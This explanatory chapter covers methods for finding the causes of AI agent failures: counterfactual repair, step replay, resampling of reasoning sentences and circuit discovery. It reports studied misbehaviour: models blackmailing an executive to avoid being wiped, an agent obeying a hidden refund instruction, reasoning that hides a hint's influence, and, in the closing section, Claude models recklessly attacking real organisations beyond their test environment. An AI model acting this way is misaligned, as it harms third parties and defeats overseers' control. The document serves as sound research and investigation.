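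The program measures the size of a change by comparing the old and new text word by word (strictly, token by token) and calculating the share of positions that match, adjusted for length. Changing "delete the old logs" to "delete the new logs" scores 0.75, because three of the four words stay in place. Changing it to "never delete the old logs" scores 0, because the added word shifts all the others. That change would be small by edit distance, which counts insertions and deletions. As with the robot's sensor readings, which change is smallest depends on how we measure it. When several corrections worked, the same one was smallest by both measures in 96% of cases for maths problems but only 58% for web questions.

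CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). Bonagiri and colleagues compared it with Self-Refine and Self-Reflection, two methods in which a model criticises its answer and then rewrites all of it. The table gives the share of failures each method repaired, followed by the similarity between the old and new text, where 1 means no change.

| Task | CausalFlow | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection |
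|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 52.4% (0.87) | 2.9% (0.99) | 21.3% (0.88) |
| Python programming | 41.2% (0.82) | 80.3% (0.68) | 56.4% (0.65) |
| Hard web questions | 21.9% (0.79) | 16.7% (0.17) | 17.3% (0.01) |
| Medical web research | 44.5% (0.84) | 3.8% (0.82) | 6.7% (0.65) |

On programming tasks, rewriting repaired up to twice as many failures but changed more of the text. Rewriting is better for someone who only wants working code. A small repair is more useful to an investigator because it points to a particular decision, while a rewritten answer could differ from the original in dozens of ways.

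The maths result is weaker than it looks. CausalFlow requires the agent to write its work as labelled steps, which reduced the agent's accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0% before any repairs. The repairs brought it back to 88.1%, so they only recovered the accuracy lost to the format.

### Whether a successful correction proves responsibility

Suppose an agent looks up a price correctly at step 2 and miscalculates the total at step 5. If a "correction" to step 2 adds the right total, the later steps may copy it and the run will succeed. Step 2 then counts as responsible even though nothing was wrong with it. A successful correction shows only that the run could still have been rescued at that step, not that the step caused the failure.

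This is a real risk in CausalFlow, because the model that writes the corrections sees the right answer, along with an instruction not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues withheld the answer, the share of corrections that worked fell from 63% to 41% on hard web questions and from 65% to 59% on medical research, but it didn't fall on maths or programming. They suggest that the answer helps the model choose among many possible corrections when there is no program to check the result. Some corrections may also have put the answer itself into the run.

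Luck can make a step look responsible. If an agent would succeed in 20% of reruns from a given step without any correction, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three corrected reruns will succeed even if the correction has no effect. To rule this out, an investigator can rerun the agent from the same point with the step unchanged, and blame the step only if the corrected version succeeds clearly more often. The correction should use only information the agent had at the time.

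Bonagiri and colleagues reran the tests for the 201 programming repairs out of 555. For the other 354, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. One passage in their appendix lists maths among the tasks they reran, but three others contradict it. They checked 30 repairs by hand on each of the two web tasks. Leaving out unclear cases, the model was right for 20 of 22 hard web questions and 25 of 29 medical ones.

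They also report how often a step the program blamed really did have a correction that led to success. The figure should be 100%, because the program blames a step only after finding such a correction. It was between 68% and 84%, which suggests that a sizeable share of the apparent repairs didn't hold up when checked again.

### Letting the agent choose again

Shah's Causal Agent Replay reruns the agent from a chosen step instead of inserting an answer there. It keeps everything before that step, has the same model redo it and all later steps many times, and counts how often the failure returns.

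Suppose a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. It decides to refund in 60% of attempts, and the later steps always carry out the decision.

| Rerun from | How often the refund happens |
|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 60% |
| Deciding what to do | 60% |
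| Issuing the refund | 100% |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% |

Rerunning from the lookup prevents the refund 40% of the time, but only because the agent then makes the decision again. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which rerunning still makes a statistically clear difference, which here is the decision. Shah calls this step the point of commitment, after which the outcome is fixed.

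The decisive error is the earliest qualifying step and the point of commitment is the latest, so they can be many steps apart. In the run where the agent misread the archive's label, the decisive error is step 2, and the point of commitment is step 8 if the agent sometimes decides against the deletion at the last moment. An engineer who wants to correct the misunderstanding needs to find the decisive error, while one who wants to add a final approval check needs to find the point of commitment.

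Redoing a step also fails to reveal the cause if the agent obeys the hidden instruction every time. The refund then happens in every rerun, whichever step it starts from, so no step appears to matter. The investigator has to change the agent's input instead, for example by removing the hidden instruction, which the tool also allows. Rerunning is only safe with simulated tools, since real ones would repeat the refund or deletion each time.

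### Dividing the blame between steps

Testing one step at a time gives misleading results when steps cause a failure together. Shah handles this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A step's Shapley value is how much the chance of failure rises when that step is fixed at what really happened, averaged over all possible orders of fixing the steps one after another.

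Shah tested this on an artificial run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published totals imply that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent redoes it. If the agent redoes both steps, the run fails 9% of the time. If we keep one mistake and the agent redoes the other step, it fails 30% of the time, and if we keep both mistakes, it always fails. Keeping a mistake therefore adds 21 percentage points to the failure rate when the agent redoes the other step and 70 when we also keep the other mistake, an average of 45.5. The tool estimated 44 and 45 points for the two mistakes, and about zero for a third step that made no difference.

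These shares add up to 91 points, the full difference between 9% and 100%. Testing each step while the other stays wrong would give 70 points each, or 140 in total.

However, an engineer can't tell from equal shares how many steps to correct. In Shah's example, correcting either step prevents the failure. In other runs, either mistake alone is enough to cause the failure, as when the agent both deleted the archive and put it on the purge list. With the same 30% rates, such a run fails 51% of the time if the agent redoes both steps, and always fails if either mistake is left in place. Each step's share is again equal, at 24.5 percentage points, but the engineer has to correct both steps. Investigators who compute Shapley values therefore still need to test which corrections are enough.

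Shah has checked the method only on artificial cases with known causes. On real runs, the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the tool samples some of the orders and reports how uncertain the result is.

### Testing the sentences in a model's reasoning

A single decision can also depend on many earlier steps, because many models write pages of reasoning before they act. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested which sentences in that reasoning influenced the outcome.

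Macar and colleagues used the Anthropic blackmail scenario from the previous section, in which a model that handles a company's email learns that Kyle, the executive about to wipe it, is having an affair. They collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models: two Qwen models, Nvidia's Llama Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek R1. For every sentence in every trace, they kept the text before it and had the model continue from there 100 times, so a trace of 50 sentences would need 5,000 continuations.

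Another model sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. To measure a sentence's importance, Macar and colleagues compared the outcomes when it was present with those when the model wrote something different in its place. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p ln(p / q)

where p is the share of each outcome without the sentence and q is its share with the sentence. The result is zero if the sentence makes no difference.

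Deleting a sentence once often doesn't show how much it mattered, because the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. The outcome then barely changes and the sentence looks unimportant, even if the idea behind it was essential. By this first measure, all types of sentence seemed about equally important.

Macar and colleagues therefore keep removing the idea. After each new continuation, they look for the sentence most similar to the one they removed. If the two are similar enough, they restart from that point and check again. An idea's resilience is the number of times it returns before disappearing. Their corrected measure, "counterfactual++ importance", uses only continuations in which the idea never comes back.

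By the corrected measure, sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing Kyle a threat to expose the affair, were more important than statements about self-preservation. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four rounds and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. With two possible outcomes, a value of 0.002 corresponds to one outcome's probability changing from 50% to about 53%.

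The result for planning sentences may be partly due to how the effect was measured. The researchers kept only continuations that never mention threatening Kyle, and those runs were probably not going to end in a threat to him anyway. The result for self-preservation doesn't have this problem. The labelling rules also counted plans as self-preservation if they stressed survival, which should have made that category look more important, yet its effect stayed close to zero. Adding self-preservation sentences to the reasoning made almost no difference either.

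Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements are more like after-the-fact justifications for the blackmail than causes of it. They don't take this as proof that the models had no self-preservation motive. Deleting the sentence leaves the emails about the wipe in place, and a model could respond to them without stating a goal. The experiment tests one visible factor and leaves the motive uncertain, as in the dispute over shutdown resistance.

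They also found that the effect of a replacement sentence depends on its source. They tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or copied from other traces had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences the model itself had produced at that point in the reasoning had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The model often ignored text that didn't fit its train of thought, so an investigator who edits reasoning by hand may wrongly conclude that the reasoning has no influence on the decision.

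### When no short list of sentences explains the result

Some influences are never stated in the reasoning, so an investigator has no statement to delete. Macar and colleagues gave a smaller DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer B. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the wrong answer by at least ten percentage points. For each, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

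They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first sentence of the trace and let it finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The share of runs that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

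The methods for finding a smallest set work poorly on a cause like this. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time without any of the trace, and each of 30 sentences adds two percentage points, bringing the rate to 70%. Removing one sentence lowers the rate by two points, and reliably detecting a change that small takes roughly 10,000 reruns with the sentence and 10,000 without it. An investigator who ran 100 of each would probably conclude that no sentence mattered.

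Looking for a smallest sufficient set would be no more informative. If the test is whether the model gives the hinted answer at least half the time, any 20 of the 30 sentences are enough. There are about 30 million such sets, and none explains more than the others.

The hint in the prompt is still a short explanation, because removing it before the run starts would prevent most of the extra wrong answers. Removing it halfway through is less effective, since the reasoning already written continues to favour the hinted answer.

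When the cause is spread out like this, investigators can look for patterns across many traces instead. Macar and colleagues did so with a small Qwen model that decided whether to interview job applicants. They changed only the name on each résumé, to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. The model almost never mentioned either as a reason, so searching a trace for a biased sentence would usually find nothing. The researchers grouped similar sentences from hundreds of traces and found that some kinds, such as remarks that the applicant was overqualified, made a rejection more likely. Differences in how often each kind of sentence appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap between applicants with names typical of Black women and those with names typical of white men.

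## Reducing the model's internals to a small circuit

A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer, as happened with the misleading hint. Investigators with access to the network can look for the cause inside it. They search for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that reproduces a behaviour when the other parts are overwritten with fixed values or values computed on another input. A circuit is therefore a sufficient set of model parts.

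In language models, the parts of a circuit are often attention heads, which move information between word positions, or edges, which are the connections between heads and other components. Some researchers instead use single neurons or, in image networks, filters.

### What to put in place of a removed part

Overwriting a part's output is called patching. The new value can be zero, the part's average over many inputs, or its value on one other input, and this choice can change the conclusion.

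In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B to pick capital cities from two options, and selected the 12 neurons that seemed to matter most. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. The neurons were almost equally active on every question, so the model needed their usual signal but probably didn't get information about any particular capital from it.

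Borrowed values are therefore a useful second check on any circuit found with zeros.

### A circuit for choosing a name

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, performs a task called indirect object identification. One example is completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences.

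The circuit has 26 heads. Some detect which name appears twice, others steer attention away from that name, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. To switch off a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over similar sentences containing three different names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated.

They measured performance as F, the average difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. With M for the whole model and C for the circuit, they made three demands:

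- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** the two still perform alike after losing the same parts, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of parts in the circuit.
- **Minimality:** every part v makes a difference, at least after the removal of some other set K, so |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large for some K.

The whole model scored 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, so it reproduced 87% of the performance.

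Knowing the circuit also helped Wang and colleagues make the model fail. The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name too. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence that instead repeated the already repeated name did not cause this problem. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

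### When backup parts take over

The model's score fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers. They had expected the model to fail, but other heads began to copy the name. They identified eight of these backup heads and suggest that the model developed them because its training randomly disabled parts of the network.

Leaving out backup heads makes a circuit smaller but less complete. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the heads that work against the right answer. Its score was within 0.1 of the whole model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. The smaller circuit is the better explanation by size and faithfulness, but it wrongly implies that the model can't do the task without its name movers. If the behaviour were harmful, an engineer who relied on this circuit would disable those heads, and the harm would continue.

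The deleted file had the same structure, with two routes to one result. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a model that contains two identical circuits and succeeds if either one works. Each circuit is faithful alone, so a search for the smallest faithful circuit would return only one. The two circuits together pass Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion, because a part of the first makes a difference once the second is removed, but they aren't even one-removal minimal in the usual sense.

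Even the 26-head circuit isn't complete. Wang and colleagues couldn't test every set K, so they tried random sets, whole groups of heads, and sets chosen step by step to make the circuit and the model differ. The first two methods produced only small differences, but the third produced differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score.

### Six parts where one would do

Even without backups, removing parts one at a time can leave a circuit far larger than necessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Six parts compute values from these inputs, and the output is the XOR of those values, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

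| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | x₂ |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ each |
| 4 and 5 | x₁ XOR x₂ each |
| 6 | Always 0 |

Parts 2 and 3 cancel each other out, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network outputs x₂. Removing a part means setting its value to 0, and a circuit is faithful if it still outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs.

The circuit {1, 2, 3} is faithful. It outputs 0 without part 1, and x₁ XOR x₂ without just part 2 or just part 3, so removing any single part makes it unfaithful. But removing parts 2 and 3 together leaves {1}, which is faithful and as small as possible. The circuit {2, 4} is also faithful, and it is subset-minimal because neither part is faithful alone.

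Hadad and colleagues add a weaker grade, quasi-minimality, which requires only that the circuit contain at least one part whose removal changes the output. They give {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} as an example that meets no stricter standard, but removing any one of its five parts changes the output, so it is also one-removal minimal. The full set of six parts is a better example, because part 6 can be removed without changing the output but part 1 can't.

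Here the usual deletion procedure can remove only part 6, whatever order it follows, so it ends with five parts when one would be enough.

### What each search guarantees

Hadad and colleagues compare three searches. The first orders the parts and repeatedly halves the range in which it looks for a breaking point, removing whole blocks at once. The other two use the deletion procedure from the file example, one in a single pass and the other in repeated passes. The table gives the number of checks for n parts and the worst case for a network of 72 parts.

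| Search | Checks | With 72 parts | Guarantee | Guarantee if the test is monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | About log₂ n | 7 | Quasi-minimal | Quasi-minimal |
| One pass | n | 72 | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit | Subset-minimal |
| Repeated passes | Up to n(n + 1)/2 | 2,628 | One-removal minimal | Subset-minimal |

A search with a weaker guarantee can still find a smaller circuit. If the halving search takes the XOR parts in order from 6 to 1, it first succeeds in removing 6, 5 and 4 together. It then fails to remove 3 as well and stops at {1, 2, 3} after two checks. This circuit is smaller than any that the one-at-a-time searches can reach. If the halving search takes the parts from 1 to 6 instead, it removes nothing.

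The XOR test isn't monotone, because the circuit {1} is faithful but adding part 2 makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter test is monotone. It requires the circuit to match the model for every combination of values the removed parts can take within a given range. That range must cover at least the inputs being tested and allow values from different inputs to occur together. This test applies strict sufficiency to parts of a network instead of facts.

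The stricter test also enlarges the network's smallest circuit from one part to five. Under this test, each removed XOR part can independently be 0 or 1 whenever some input would give it that value. Changing any of the first five parts then flips the output, so the smallest circuit is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}.

The hitting-set rule from the section on conflicting rules helps find a smallest circuit when the test is monotone. Hadad and colleagues look for small sets of parts whose removal breaks the model, then compute the smallest set that contains at least one part from each. If that set passes the test, it is a smallest circuit. Some of the sets they computed this way for a network for handwritten digits passed.

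### Proved circuits and sampled circuits

Hadad and colleagues used a verifier to test whether the outputs of circuits in four image networks stayed close to those of the full network. They built most circuits from three images at a time, setting removed parts to zero. One version of the search checked each removal only on those images. The other accepted a removal only if the verifier proved that the circuit still matched the network on every slightly altered version of the images.

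| Network | Parts in network | Parts kept, sampled | Sampled circuits that held up | Parts kept, proved | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

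All the proved circuits were reliable because the search removed a part only when it could prove the removal was safe. They needed only about one to three more parts than the sampled circuits, so a few missing parts made most of the sampled circuits unreliable. However, the sampling-based search took less than a second.

A second experiment kept the images fixed and varied the values of the removed parts. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found by replacing those parts with zeros or averages passed this test. Proved circuits were about the same size, or smaller for handwritten digits (17 neurons instead of 19 or 20).

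The taxiing result is hardly a reduction, since it keeps almost seven of eight filters. These networks are also tiny compared with large language models, which verifiers still cannot handle.

### Testing published circuits for spare parts

For larger models, a statistical test can at least detect unnecessary edges. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, measure how much the circuit's performance changes when they remove one edge. To estimate how large the change would be if the edge were irrelevant, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges and measure the change, repeating this up to 10,000 times. If the evidence shows that removing the real edge doesn't change performance more than 90% of these random removals do, they call the edge unnecessary. They also correct for testing many edges, since some would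 otherwise look unnecessary by chance.

They tested six published circuits. Two that programmers had built into a model by hand passed, as did two from very small transformers. The two from GPT-2 small failed. The circuit for choosing a name could lose about 20% of its edges with little effect, and the circuit for completing a range of years with a later year could lose about half.

This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head in the name circuit mattered, because the two studies used different tests. Wang and colleagues counted a head as necessary if it mattered after other heads were removed, while Shi and colleagues removed one edge from an otherwise intact circuit. A backup head can pass the first test even if its edges fail the second. Trimming the circuit to satisfy Shi and colleagues' statistical test may therefore remove the backups that a repair would have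 to deal with.

### One circuit or many

A model may have several circuits for the same task, even if a search returns only one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternatives by penalising each new circuit for reusing edges from earlier ones. For the name task in GPT-2, they found two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both produced the right name every time, with everything else set to zero. The two shared only 96 edges, about 4% of their combined edges. Twenty such circuits had only 11 edges in common.

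On their own, those 11 edges still gave over 90% accuracy, and three of them gave 87%. The three form a chain from the input, through an early layer and one attention head, to the output. An engineer who tested edges one at a time would conclude that none of the three mattered, because removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

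Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that circuits can look different but work the same way. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of either common or rare words. The circuits' edges differed, but circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. As a control, the researchers trained small models to use two different rules, and their tests correctly detected the difference.

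Both studies reject the idea that a search finds the only circuit for a task, but they disagree about whether the alternative circuits share an essential core. Chen and colleagues' 11 shared edges look like such a core. The reply is that a search can avoid the three most important edges if the task is split into two sentence patterns, depending on which name comes first, and each pattern gets its own circuit. When both patterns were treated as one task, the search found no accurate circuit without those edges. The disagreement therefore depends partly on what counts as one behaviour, which investigators have to settle when they write the failure test.

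Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. They also warn about a common testing shortcut that keeps every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit instead of only the edges the search selected. The shortcut raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit can seem to work because the test restored edges the search had removed.

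There can also be several ways to change an answer. Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from the model Qwen3-32B, which changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from Scar to Simba. Yavuz ran a similar test on three smaller models, using questions that require an intermediate answer, such as Simba. Setting 12 neurons to the values they had when the model answered only the first part of the question usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer.

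Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. On the *Lion King* question, four, seven or eight neurons were enough to change the preference, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident and four of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line between less and more confident cases after seeing some of the results, so the link with confidence needs to be tested on new cases.

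### Proofs that pay for what they leave out

A circuit that omits a backup scores better for being smaller and is not penalised for the omission. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use a measure that penalises omissions. They use what they know about a network's internals to prove a lower bound on its accuracy, then judge the proof by its length and by how close the bound is to the true accuracy.

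One study trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend much more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to most. A proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
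| Analyse the network's three internal paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how attention works | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The third is shorter still but guarantees much less, because the explanation isn't exact. A proof has to treat anything it leaves unexplained as doing the most harm possible, so leaving out a part that matters weakens the guarantee.

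The same caution makes the method hard to scale. A network contains many small irregularities that nobody can explain. They mostly have little effect in practice, but a proof has to allow for all of them combining in the worst way, so the guarantee can become useless even when the network works well.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI alignment, has proposed a measure called surprise accounting, which doesn't assume the worst case. It adds the number of bits needed to state an explanation to the bits of surprise that remain once we accept it. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss has one bit of surprise and a certain outcome has zero.

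In the deleted-file example, four facts can each be true or false, which gives 16 combinations, and the file disappears if (A and B) or C. We assume that naming a fact takes two bits and writing "and" or "or" takes one. If an explanation doesn't cover a combination, we treat both outcomes as equally likely.

| Explanation | Cost of stating it | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16 | 16 bits |
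| The file disappears whenever C holds | 2 | 8 | 10 bits |
| It disappears if (A and B) or C, and otherwise survives | 8 | 0 | 8 bits |

The smallest sufficient set, {C}, gives the second explanation, which is short but leaves half the combinations unexplained. The third is four times as long but has the lowest total because it includes the second route to the deletion. This result depends on the bit values chosen. If naming a fact took three bits, the second and third explanations would tie at 11.

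ARC's own example is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. With no explanation, there are 256 bits of surprise. The final gate is an OR, which is true for three of its four possible inputs. Pointing this out takes one bit and leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits of surprise. Describing how the NOT gates are arranged lengthens the explanation to 16 bits and leaves 91 bits of surprise, so the total of explanation and surprise barely changes. Another seven bits describe the pattern of AND and OR gates, which shows that the two halves of the network always give opposite answers, so one of them must be true. The full explanation is 23 bits long and leaves no surprise.

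Someone who stopped extending the explanation as soon as doing so brought little benefit would have ended at the OR gate. The description of the NOT gates was nearly useless alone but necessary for the complete explanation.

For a real network, the remaining surprise is an estimate. ARC assumes that unexplained parts have no hidden pattern until someone points one out, so its estimates can be much closer to a network's true performance than what a proof guarantees. But the estimates can be wrong if nobody has noticed a backup or a rare trigger.

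### How far these methods reach for unsafe behaviour

The circuits described here explain how language models choose names, continue sequences and answer trivia. To apply the same methods to an agent that deletes an archive, investigators would have to reduce the deletion to something they can score, such as whether the agent's next word begins a delete command or a question to the user. They would also need matching prompts that differ only in the fact under investigation, such as whether the archive is labelled temporary. The resulting circuit would explain one choice on one kind of prompt. If the agent had already decided to delete the archive during several pages of earlier reasoning, that choice might be the least informative part of the run.

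Researchers who report a small circuit should state which prompts and replacement values they used, and whether the unsafe behaviour stops when they disable the circuit in the full model.

ARC has the more ambitious aim of estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe and training it until the estimate is acceptably low. This could cover failures too rare to appear in testing. But ARC's *Competing with sampling* says the explanation behind such an estimate could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would read it, and the overseer would see only the estimate.

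## Deciding whether the short explanation goes far enough

A short explanation can be correct and still not go far enough. "The agent had write permission" partly explains why a file disappeared, but not why the agent treated a vague order as a reason to delete it. In July 2026, Anthropic published a short explanation of three security incidents involving its Claude models, and within six weeks it had replaced it with a longer and less comfortable one.

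### The July explanation

Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described exercises in which models reached the real internet and broke into the systems of three organisations:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.
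- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated company's system instead.

The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises had left a connection open. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model). On this account, the models attacked real systems because they believed, arguably with good reason, that everything they could reach was part of the simulation.

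Anthropic could confirm the open connection by inspecting the test environment, but its evidence for the belief came mainly from the models' written reasoning. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described an operational failure and two alignment problems. In September, the company withdrew the July reading in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and conceded that the models' statements were not enough to justify such confident claims about their beliefs.

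The September assessment calls the two problems biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. It also discloses a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Testing what Mythos 5 believed

If an honest mistake explained the attack, Mythos 5 should have had trouble telling that the systems were real, and clearer evidence should have made it hold back. Anthropic tested both predictions.

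For the first, the researchers showed each output from the original run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had described only about 1% that way, had treated 72% as part of the simulation, and hadn't addressed the question for the other 27%.

Some of this gap may have been reasonable, because the model in the original run had read that it had no internet access, while the copies saw only the outputs. Giving the copies the original instructions as well, but not the reasoning in between, would make the comparison fairer.

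The false statement can't explain everything, though. The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers. Around 180 actions later, it did so in about 15%, even though the prompt hadn't changed and the model had seen more evidence that the systems were real.

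To test the second prediction, the researchers edited what the model had just seen at chosen points in the trace and reran it from there. When they added signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns, about as often as before.

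This looks like indifference to real harm, but a model can say that a target might be real without believing that it is. When the researchers asked afterwards whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the model said they might in 17% of the reruns with added evidence and 10% of those without, a difference within the margin of error. It may have noticed the added evidence and explained it away.

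Stronger evidence did change its behaviour. When the researchers added one line stating outright that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. The July explanation was therefore right that the model's belief mattered, but it left out that the belief depended partly on what the model was already doing.

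### The momentum effect

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued its attack mainly because it had already started. To test this, the researchers inserted a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between reading this message and reaching the harmful action.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which the model stopped |
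|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The same sentence stopped the model nine times in ten when it came last, but fewer than half the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. An investigator who reports the smallest change that would have prevented a failure should therefore also report where in the trace it was inserted.

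The name implies an explanation that the experiment doesn't fully establish. Models may simply give more weight to the latest message. Filling the gap with neutral text instead of the model's own attack would help separate the two possibilities. The results also don't show how well a scope rule in the original prompt would have worked. The rule would have been hundreds of turns back by the time of the upload, but it might have stopped the plan from forming.

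### One open connection, several reasons

The three models in the July report all had an unintended route to the internet, but different edits stopped them.

| Model | How it described the real systems | Edit with little effect | Edit that stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | More signs that they were real | An explicit statement that the host was real, which ended the original route |
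| Internal research model | Simulated, until near the end | A neutral sentence in its reasoning | A sentence in its reasoning asserting that the situation was real |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A record showing that the company had existed for years | A message from the operator forbidding access |

Opus 4.7's behaviour depended mainly on permission. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited reruns and 67% of reruns with the company record added. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and the operator's message reduced it to zero. An engineer who assumed that all three models had made the same mistake might have improved the realism cues and left Opus 4.7's behaviour unchanged.

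The research model shows how explaining a single run can mislead. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that this model, the newest of the three, had recognised a real company and stopped. But when the researchers replayed that moment, allowing up to ten further actions each time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, half of all runs would end within about 120 actions. If its decisions depend on one another, it could continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

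The lack of a way to end the task also mattered. When the researchers told the research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it did so in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. In the January incident, the early Opus 4.6 had made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software blocked each attempt.

### How far to trust the reassessment

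Anthropic lists several weaknesses in its methods. Models don't always write down what influences them, and their answers to follow-up questions changed with the wording. The reruns started partway through runs that already contained misbehaviour, which the model may have just continued. Other language models graded most of the results, so Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage. Its tools for reading the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that the model had unspoken doubts about the simulation, but Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive on its own.

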